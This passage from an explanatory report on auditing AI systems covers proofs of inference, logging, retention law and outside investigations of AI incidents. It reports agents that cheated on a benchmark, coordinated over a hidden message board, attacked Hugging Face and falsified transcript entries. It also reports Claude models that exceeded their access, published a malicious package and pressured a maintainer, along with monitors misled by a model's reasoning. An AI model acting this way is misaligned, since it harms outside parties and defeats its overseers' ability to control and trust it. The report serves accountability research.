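Converting a model to whole numbers also changes its output. In Lim and Yong's tests, the converted model and the original had the same most likely next token only about 85% of the time, so a proof in December about the converted model would not show what the original wrote in September. The provider would have to serve the converted model from the start. *Sable* describes a serving engine that does this with models of about 30 billion parameters, taking 38 milliseconds per token for Qwen3-32B and 201 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

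### Proving only a sample

Providers can avoid most of the computation needed for proofs by committing to their intermediate results when they answer and later proving only a random part. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to the model and to the scores behind each answer, and an auditor demands proofs for randomly chosen requests. Storing the scores takes about one kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models. CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and LambdaClass, applies a similar approach to open-weight models while they run on their normal GPU servers.

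These methods can be fast. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that commits to an entire run of Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds and checks a proof in 12 milliseconds. Its proofs are larger than zkLLM's (3.4 megabytes versus 183 kilobytes) and cover only a path through the network. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports an overhead, relative to one pass, of 0.97% for the provider and 0.12% for the verifier.

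Sampling gives weak protection in a single case. Lim and Yong's proof for the 70-billion-parameter model always covers the parts that touch the input and the output, but only three of the other 161. If one of those 161 were false, the proof would have a 1.9% chance of including it. Detecting such cheating with 95% probability would take 160 independent audits, but the shop refused the kettle refund only once. The run had room for just eight tokens, and the timings imply that the whole-number model took about 13 hours to process them, not counting the proof.

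The random choice of sample must also come from a source outside the provider, after the provider has committed. If the provider can predict the sample, it can keep changing its false values slightly until the sample misses them. On GPT-2, each attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds.

### Finding events that nobody logged

If the shop ran the kettle request several times and kept only one run, all the methods above would authenticate that run. To find the other runs, an auditor needs evidence the shop could not have omitted on its own.

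*Sequence numbers* can reveal missing entries if a separate service issues each number before the agent can make a model call or a refund. The shop would then have to explain why its log goes from 2070 to 2072. *aiAuthZ* checks for such gaps, and its log also covers refused actions. If the log instead numbers entries as they arrive, an unlogged event leaves no gap because it never gets a number.

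*Independent collection points* record events on systems the agent doesn't control. *aiAuthZ* runs on a different machine from the agent, and the agent holds neither the keys nor the policy, so a compromised agent can't rewrite the record. The collection point must be on the only route to the action. If the refund tool also accepts requests directly, the agent can bypass the collection point.

Rounding can occasionally reveal hidden work on a server. In Cankaya's experiments, adding requests to a batch usually changed the exact numbers for the first request, though less reliably for long prompts. If a provider reports a batch of four requests but runs five, the numbers may therefore not match its report. Batch-invariant kernels make answers easier to reproduce, but they remove this clue and so can make unreported requests harder to detect.

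*Cross-checks* compare the log with records that other parties made for their own reasons. Suppose the shop's log lists 412 model calls on 2 September, but the provider billed it for 415. The three missing calls could be harmless retries or discarded runs of the kettle request, and the provider's request numbers and times might show which. A payment company's records would show an unlogged refund but not a refusal. The best independent record of a refusal may be the customer's copy of the chat.

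## Investigations by outsiders and what they could reconstruct

People who investigate a real incident usually have to ask the operator for its records, and they can't be sure they have seen everything. The most detailed public investigation of this kind took place in summer 2026, after a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation), worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

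### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a test program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal package store, and some discovered they could leave messages there.

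About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking more for information about how the benchmark's automated scorer worked than for the answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to an unreleased model that OpenAI calls HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"), and the other 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

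The investigators could reconstruct the main events day by day. An agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet on 10 July, hundreds of agents turned to the attack on 11 July, and activity fell sharply on 12 July when many runs ended. They never learned why so many runs stopped then, cutting short two batches of agents that had started at different times.

### Three visits and a growing set of records

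OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data and question staff. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

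The original plan was a single visit from 29 to 31 July. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts, then all 1.2 million board entries late on the last day. Most of the entries were fragments, because agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. Once reassembled, the entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages, plus some that the investigators could not classify.

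OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. Such a search finds agents that broke in, but it can miss those that planned, advised or assigned the work. During a second visit on 5 and 6 August, the investigators took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and looked for their authors in the transcripts they had. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

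OpenAI then invited the team back for 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a plain text search for the board's address. Of these, 1,074 came from HPIM and 122 from Sol. This set partly overlapped with the earlier one, and together they contained about 1,300 transcripts.

The fuller set corrected a basic misunderstanding. Many messages contained the word "PHASEONE", which the investigators had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually for an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. An account written after the first two visits would have mistaken one of the main organisers for a project stage.

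### Tracing 100 messages

To estimate how complete the final set of transcripts was, the investigators drew 100 ordinary messages at random from those posted between 7 and 13 July. They had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each message. The method works because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same activity. If OpenAI had failed to supply an agent's transcript, that agent's messages would still be on the board, but the search would not find the actions that wrote them.

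| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| **Found the agent and the action that wrote the message** | 93 |
| **Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message** | 3 |
| **Found the agent, but a container reset had erased that activity** | 2 |
| **Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons** | 1 |
| **Found an agent whose script probably posted the message, but not when** | 1 |
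| **Did not find the agent** | 1 |

These published figures add up to 101, so one message seems to appear in two rows, but the discrepancy makes little difference. The search found a probable author for 99 of the 100 messages, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 only just supports that conclusion, because one failure in 100 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true share as low as about 95%.

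An agent's transcript can be incomplete. A container reset returned an agent's workspace to an earlier state and erased recent activity from both the transcript and the agent's memory, though messages already on the board stayed there. One agent found messages it had written but could not remember sending. Other transcripts stopped early. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board, based on 93 exact matches out of 100, but the true figure could be as low as about 87%.

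The investigators also directly estimated how much activity was lost to resets. Their first calculation gave 7.5% of the time the agents ran after finding the board. They considered this too high and lowered the estimate to 3% to 4%, which fits the tracing test. Readers can't check the adjustment because OpenAI redacted the reasons for it to protect its intellectual property.

The tracing test cannot detect agents that read the board without posting. Agents also exchanged files and messages in other places, including outside services, although scans of the transcripts suggested this was a small minority of their communication. The board may also have been altered before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July agents had obtained administrator rights on a cluster that was running the package store. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed,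 and they think it unlikely that anyone altered the board in an important way.

About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though every case the investigators found was small and easy to spot.

### Rebuilding the clock

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. Without them, nobody could place the actions of 1,200 agents in one sequence, so the investigators devised their own way to time the actions.

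The investigators searched the transcripts for moments when an agent saw the real time, for example because it had asked its computer for the date. They then spaced the steps between two such moments evenly in time. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160, they placed step 120 at 10:10. This assumes that every step takes equally long. If a single command at step 110 had taken 25 minutes, step 120 would have happened at about 10:27.

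The investigators tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, known times tend to come in clusters, so most of these tests had another known time close by. The method could fail badly where known times were sparse, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. OpenAI also checked 20 of the investigators' times against the exact ones. The ten they had read from the transcripts were accurate to within seconds, and the ten they had estimated to within a few minutes.

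The estimated times are accurate enough to show when the agents turned from cheating research to the attack, but they are often too coarse to show which of two agents had an idea first. In one case, the investigators could not tell whether other agents had ignored several early discoveries or the estimated times were wrong.

### An analyst from the same family

Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 300 words a minute would need about 125 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the model use for free, worth an estimated $400,000, and by the third visit had raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR took no payment for the investigation.

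The AI agents ran twelve searches over all the transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. They rated the passages they found, and further agents summarised the results. One search, for agents that had tried to warn a human, found between three and six that had briefly considered it and none that had done so.

Wijk and colleagues call this reliance on AI a serious limitation and give convincing examples. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often buried the most important findings. The investigators ran out of time to read and use much of the output from three of the twelve searches.

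The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved it.

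Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but are not confident they would have caught it if it had. They note that reading transcripts full of cooperating agents might have made cooperation more salient to the model.

Using a different company's model would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest but would still have allowed ordinary mistakes. For now, the message counts and the tracing test deserve more trust than the accounts of what agents intended, because they rest on text that a person can look up. Sol selected the passages behind those accounts from a body of text too large for anyone to read, and the investigators could check only some of them.

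### Why nobody ran the episode again

The investigators could read what HPIM had written, including its full reasoning, but they could not run it. OpenAI told them that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the incident and that its own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible safety measure, but it ruled out re-execution and statistical re-runs for the model behind most of the attack, at least while the restriction lasted. OpenAI did not report deleting the model, so someone could still test it later.

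A complete re-run would be very difficult even with the model. The agents changed one another's behaviour through a shared board, so it would need more than a thousand of them running at once, with the package store in the right state and the messages arriving in roughly the right order. Replaying a single agent would be far more practical. An investigator could restore one agent's transcript to just before it joined the attack, remove the invitation another agent had sent, and see how often the agent still took part.

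Without such tests, the explanation of the agents' motives depends on their written reasoning. Many agents wrote that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check. The belief appears so often, and fits the agents' actions so well, that it very probably mattered. But the transcripts can't show how much it mattered, or whether the attack would have happened if OpenAI had told the agents how their work would be scored.

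### Who set the terms

The obvious criticism of the investigation is that OpenAI, the company under scrutiny, controlled its limits. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training, where agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The parties also agreed to leave out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned remedies. The investigation did not cover three of the questions that METR had earlier said such an inquiry should cover: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The last two would have required experiments on the model or access to its training.

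OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. The private version of the findings quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made edits in response. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

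The investigators respond to the criticism by saying that their access improved whenever they pointed out a gap. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data and offered to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI at first chose to go ahead without the data, because assembling it would have taken substantial extra time. The next draft therefore warned that the transcripts probably covered a minority of the attack. Within a week OpenAI confirmed the problem and invited the team back to work with a much larger dataset. The investigators also state at the top of the published version that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

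The tracing test answers the worry that OpenAI hand-picked the evidence, because it would have exposed a large gap, but it doesn't answer the objection about scope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found the outsiders' account far more revealing than OpenAI's own, which had disappointed him because it barely reflected on decision-making and safety culture. The outsiders had agreed not to examine most of those matters. Mowshowitz also assumed their findings were accurate, as almost any reader must, since the transcripts are not public.

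Redaction can deprive readers of much more than it did here. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a question unrelated to any incident. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose whether there were redactions and whether they mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they can't judge whether METR drew the right conclusions from it.

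### The Claude incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The tests' instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

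Even Anthropic, which owned the records, had difficulty finding all the relevant incidents. Its July search used AI agents to look through about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic discovered this group in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, and found the incident only because that outside organisation had asked for the records. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

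In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it could see was part of a simulation, and the company assumed that Claude believed this. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a later assessment. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing with the task and were reckless about possible harm. It concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

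The revision rested partly on re-runs. Anthropic still had the models, so it could restart the transcripts partway through with altered evidence and compare the continuations. The most worrying incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which took 1,881 actions trying to solve a hacking exercise. It published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic re-ran the model from action 67, just before it committed to this plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of continuations in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

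Mythos 5's behaviour changed only when the evidence was unmistakable. When Anthropic added a line stating that the server was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, but it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of continuations. In another test, the researchers inserted a reminder to leave all other systems alone. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

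The re-runs also showed that one episode was less reassuring than it had seemed. An internal research model had broken into third-party accounts, realised they were real, and stopped. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most of the runs. The original transcript was accurate, but someone who read only that would have overestimated how reliably the model stopped.

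Questioning the model after the event was less useful. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers. The figure was close to zero by the time it published the package, then rose to about 40% when the software shortened the conversation to save space, although nothing outside the conversation had changed. The model also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers told it that its answer was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

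These were partial re-runs. Another Claude model invented the tool responses in the longer continuations, each of which started from a history in which Mythos 5 had already left the exercise. Anthropic therefore also built a full simulation of a similar situation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs there, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so their results are weak evidence about what they would do on the real internet.

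Anthropic also relied on AI graders and could not check all their output by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict in one condition will usually be too strict in the other. The incident also showed a risk of delegating this work to AI. When Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning, the software missed the attack because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Sol may have been susceptible to the same error when it read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

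In all of this, Anthropic was investigating its own models. The company has published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its reading. OpenAI did not do this for HPIM. Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and hear confidential information from employees. METR had not published its findings by early December 2026.

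In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an outside body, had run the tests itself. It did 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks in its own research environment, with internet access deliberately switched on. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) describes the worst of these runs, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

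AISI controlled the test environment and Anthropic controlled the model, so neither could do a full reconstruction alone. They published separate analyses on 23 October. AISI may have had a less direct view of the model's reasoning than Anthropic did. The Record mentions that Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's chain of thought. If a tester's log contains only the summary, the tester can't tell what the smaller model left out.

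The Hugging Face inquiry and these two cases have since led to standing arrangements that give some outside reviewers regular access to the companies.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

In an earlier investigation, *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), journalists were able to run a much smaller model themselves. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model, its code and its training data. The city of Rotterdam had used the model to rank welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud, and had stopped using it in 2021.

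The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' impressions. It passed them through 500 decision trees, each a branching series of simple questions, and combined the results into one score. It used no random numbers when it scored someone, so the journalists didn't need a seed or hundreds of repetitions.

The reporters could therefore change a characteristic and see how the score changed. They found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. If they had only had the city's list of people selected for investigation, they would have struggled to separate the effect of gender from other differences between the men and women on it.

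Changing one value at a time can produce a profile of a person who could not exist. If an investigator changes "has a partner" to "no" but leaves the length of the relationship at six years, the resulting score doesn't apply to any possible person. Investigators have to change related values together, just as an auditor who edits an agent's history may also have to edit the database.

Running the model also isn't enough to reconstruct a particular person's case. An investigator needs the person's 315 values on the day the city calculated the score, the cut-off the city applied, and a record of what the caseworker did next. A welfare recipient's circumstances can change within months, so putting today's values into the old model could produce a different score from the one the city used.

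### The data from a Tesla crash

The main difficulty in *Benavides v. Tesla* was obtaining the record. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. McGee dropped a phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

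The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent video and other data about the collision to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its own copy. The plaintiffs asked for this data for years, but Tesla maintained that it could not find it. A specialist working for the plaintiffs eventually recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer, including evidence that Tesla had received the upload. Tesla then found a copy on its own servers. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data. Tesla admitted that it had handled the matter clumsily but denied that it had meant to conceal anything.

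The recovery depended on a second record of the same event. If the car's computer had been destroyed, the plaintiffs would have had little evidence to challenge Tesla's statement. As in the tracing test on the message board, a second record is stronger evidence than a company's assurance that it has searched.

The plaintiffs used the data to argue that Autopilot had detected the danger ahead and should have warned the driver or braked. Tesla replied that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control, and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash. A record of the car's speed, the driver's inputs and the objects the car detected can establish most of the sequence of events, but the jury had to decide whether Tesla should have designed the system differently. On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned one third of the responsibility to Tesla, which faced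 about $243 million in damages, most of them punitive.

### The records compared

The table lists what the investigators had available in each case. For the Claude incidents, it describes Anthropic's own inquiry because METR's is not finished.

| Case | Held | Missing or doubtful | Was the model run again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI agents and Hugging Face** | About 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning; 1.2 million board entries; staff interviews | Times of single actions; activity lost in resets; integrity of some transcripts; details that OpenAI redacted | No; HPIM was unavailable |
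| **Claude incidents** | Transcripts, the models and their internal activations | The original outside systems, which the researchers had to simulate; an independent check | Yes, from chosen points with altered evidence, and in a full simulation |
| **Rotterdam welfare model** | Model, code and training data | The link between a score and the city's decision about a particular person | Yes, on the journalists' own computers |
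| ***Benavides v. Tesla*** | Data recovered from the car; later, the copy on Tesla's servers | Years in which Tesla did not produce its copy; disagreement about what the data meant | The dispute centred on recorded data |

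## Legal duties to keep records, and reasons to delete them

An auditor can replay an episode only if someone still has the records. From late 2027, EU law will require companies to keep logs from certain AI systems. Data protection law, customers' contracts and the risk of a leak give the same companies reasons to delete those logs.

### Logs and documents under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to *high-risk* systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as lifts (Annex I). Others are used for listed purposes, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness (Annex III). Handling refunds is not on the list, so the Act does not require the kettle shop to log anything. If the shop's refund agent also assessed whether a customer could afford to pay in instalments, it would probably be high-risk.

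Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system after its release. The article prescribes the contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The article does not mention prompts, model versions or random seeds.

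The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives providers the same duty. Other laws, especially on data protection, take precedence over both articles.

Six months is a short time to keep logs that an investigation may need. Anthropic, for example, did not find its January 2026 incident until August. A company that keeps logs for only six months would have deleted the January logs by then.

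*Technical documentation* is a separate record that describes the system rather than its individual decisions. Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider to write it, and Annex IV lists its contents, including the design, software versions, test results and relevant changes over the system's life. Article 18 requires the provider to keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. An auditor investigating a 2028 decision in 2035 might therefore find a full description of the system but no log of what it did.

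None of these duties applies yet. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Its preamble cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons. The amendment left Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 unchanged, though it lets smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

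Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the shop launched its instalment agent in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design, the logging duty might never apply. Replacing the underlying model could end the exemption, if that counts as a significant change. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

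The amendment also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, order operators under its direct supervision to retain all the data and documents needed to check their compliance. This could help auditors, but it can't recover logs that an operator has already erased.

### The logging standards

Because Article 12 is so general, companies will probably rely on technical standards to decide what to log. Two are in preparation, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the international standard had just reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. In September 2026, a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* still listed the international standard as a final draft. European publication dates are set for mid-2027, about six months before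 the first logging duties begin.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from its logs. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This standard requires much less than a replay. A log could show that the approved version of the refund agent handled the kettle request with its usual tools, but not contain enough to reproduce the refusal. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires its logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and its source, which can be longer than the Act's six months.

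The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, published as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), bases the choice of which events to log mainly on risk. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what matters until the system is running. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, says the draft requires details of errors, including failed operations, retries and fallbacks. An auditor could use a record of retries to explain why a customer received the same $40 refund twice. But the kettle refusal was an ordinary answer from a working system, so it produced no error to log.

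*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from confused delegation or weak human oversight. The coffee machine refund is an example, since staff gave their approvals in a separate chat program. The argument is persuasive as advice to auditors, but it is still uncertain how far Article 12 requires records of delegation and oversight.

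### Testing a compliant log

Suppose the shop's agent were high-risk and its log for the kettle case recorded the time, the agent's version, the tool it called, the order age the tool returned, and the outcome. Such a log would plausibly satisfy Article 12. The auditor could see that the lookup returned 34 days and that the agent refused the refund.

It would not be enough for recorded replay, because it leaves out the full responses and the requests behind them. The shop may log these too, as many developers do for debugging, but the Act does not require it.

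Re-execution is even harder, because these articles don't require anyone to preserve a model. The Act requires technical documentation to be kept for ten years, which can easily be longer than the model it describes is available. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, was available for 16 months.

Article 25 might give the shop some leverage over its model supplier. As amended, it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The shop could reasonably ask for dated notices of model changes. It would have a weaker case for seeing the supplier's hidden system message, because the Act does not require the shop to keep the compiled instruction set.

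### Trading records under MiFID II

EU financial law has had stricter rules since 2018 under MiFID II, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive. Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which fills in the directive's details, requires investment firms to keep records from which a regulator can reconstruct each key stage of every transaction. If a firm corrects a record, the regulator must be able to see its contents before the correction.

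Firms that use high-frequency trading must also keep accurate, time-ordered records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, for five years. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 specifies the fields, including the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. It also requires a record of every material change to the trading software, showing what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. Another 2017 regulation required the clocks used for high-frequency trading to stay within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time. By contrast, the transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues had no times for individual actions.

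Trading venues keep their own records of the same orders, so a regulator can compare records from two parties with different interests. The AI Act requires both providers and deployers to keep logs, but both sets of logs come from the same system and might be copies of a single file.

The table compares the two regimes with the four things an auditor needs for a replay:

| | AI Act, high-risk systems | MiFID II, high-frequency trading |
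|---|---|---|
| **Rule bundle** | No stored package required; the documentation describes the design | Records of trading limits and risk controls |
| **Version history** | Relevant changes, in the technical documentation | Every material software change, with its date, author and approver |
| **Compiled instruction set** | Not required | No close equivalent; each order has prescribed fields |
| **Replay environment** | Not required | Not required for past trades |

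The AI Act therefore requires part of the version history and none of the other three in the form that replay needs. The trading rules require more but, like the Act, do not require a firm to run its algorithm again. Orders are also easier to record because they consist largely of a price, a quantity and a few codes, whereas an equivalent record for the refund agent would include whatever the customer chose to write.

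### Privacy, contracts and cost

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits the personal data an organisation handles to what it needs for a stated purpose. The organisation may not keep the data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. People can often demand that an organisation erase their data, but not if it must keep the data by law or needs it for legal claims.

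Datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. A deployer of a high-risk system can cite this minimum to justify keeping its logs. The kettle shop's refund agent is not high-risk, so the shop needs its own justification, such as the time that customers have to bring a claim. Keeping the full text of every chat would be harder to justify than keeping the outcome.

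Data minimisation and replay conflict most directly over details that look irrelevant. Suppose the customer mentioned that a hospital stay had delayed the return. This is sensitive health data, and the 30-day rule makes no exception for illness, so the shop has a good reason to delete the sentence. But the sentence was part of the model's input and may have affected the answer. The shop has to decide what to keep before the audit, when nobody can yet know which sentences mattered.

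Contracts with model providers often shorten how long records are kept. Willison reports that OpenAI had a 30-day retention policy for API output before a court intervened in 2025. Under such a policy, the provider would delete its copy of the 2 September refusal in early October, two months before the audit. Some business customers negotiate *zero retention*, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or answers after responding. This protects confidential data, but the shop then has the only copy of the exchange, and the auditor can't check it against the provider's records.

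The text is cheap to store because it takes up little space. At roughly four characters per token, a refund case with two model calls of 7,000 tokens each takes up about 56 kilobytes, so a million cases would fit in 56 gigabytes, less than most phones can hold. Saving repeated copies of the order database would take far more space. The ISO/IEC draft warns that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down. The largest costs may come later, when a company has to search old logs, remove personal details or deal with a data breach.

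### The New York Times v. OpenAI

In a New York copyright case, a court overrode OpenAI's deletion policy. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023 for using its articles to train models without permission. The newspaper also alleged that the models could reproduce its articles, so users' conversations became evidence.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered temporary chats, conversations that users had chosen to delete, and output from the API. OpenAI asked the court to reconsider or narrow the order, but the court refused within days, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025).

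OpenAI objected that the order was difficult to implement and conflicted with the GDPR. Dataconomy's *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein rejected these arguments, noting that OpenAI's terms of service allowed it to keep data for legal reasons. Users who deleted their chats may still have expected them to be erased. OpenAI said in June 2025 that the order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because it had never stored their data. This protected those customers' privacy, but it also meant OpenAI had no copy of their conversations to preserve.

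The open-ended duty lasted about four and a half months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), signed in October, records the parties' agreement to end it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and, as Willison (2025) notes, data from accounts that the Times had flagged.

The parties then disputed how many logs OpenAI should hand over. The news organisations wanted 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The Decoder reports that OpenAI estimated it would need about 12 weeks to prepare the smaller set and 36 weeks for the larger, because staff had to retrieve the data from an offline system and process it. Even at the faster rate, ten billion conversations would take almost 58 years. OpenAI had an interest in making the work sound slow, but its estimate suggests that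 a company can hold an enormous archive and be unable to search most of it before a lawsuit ends.

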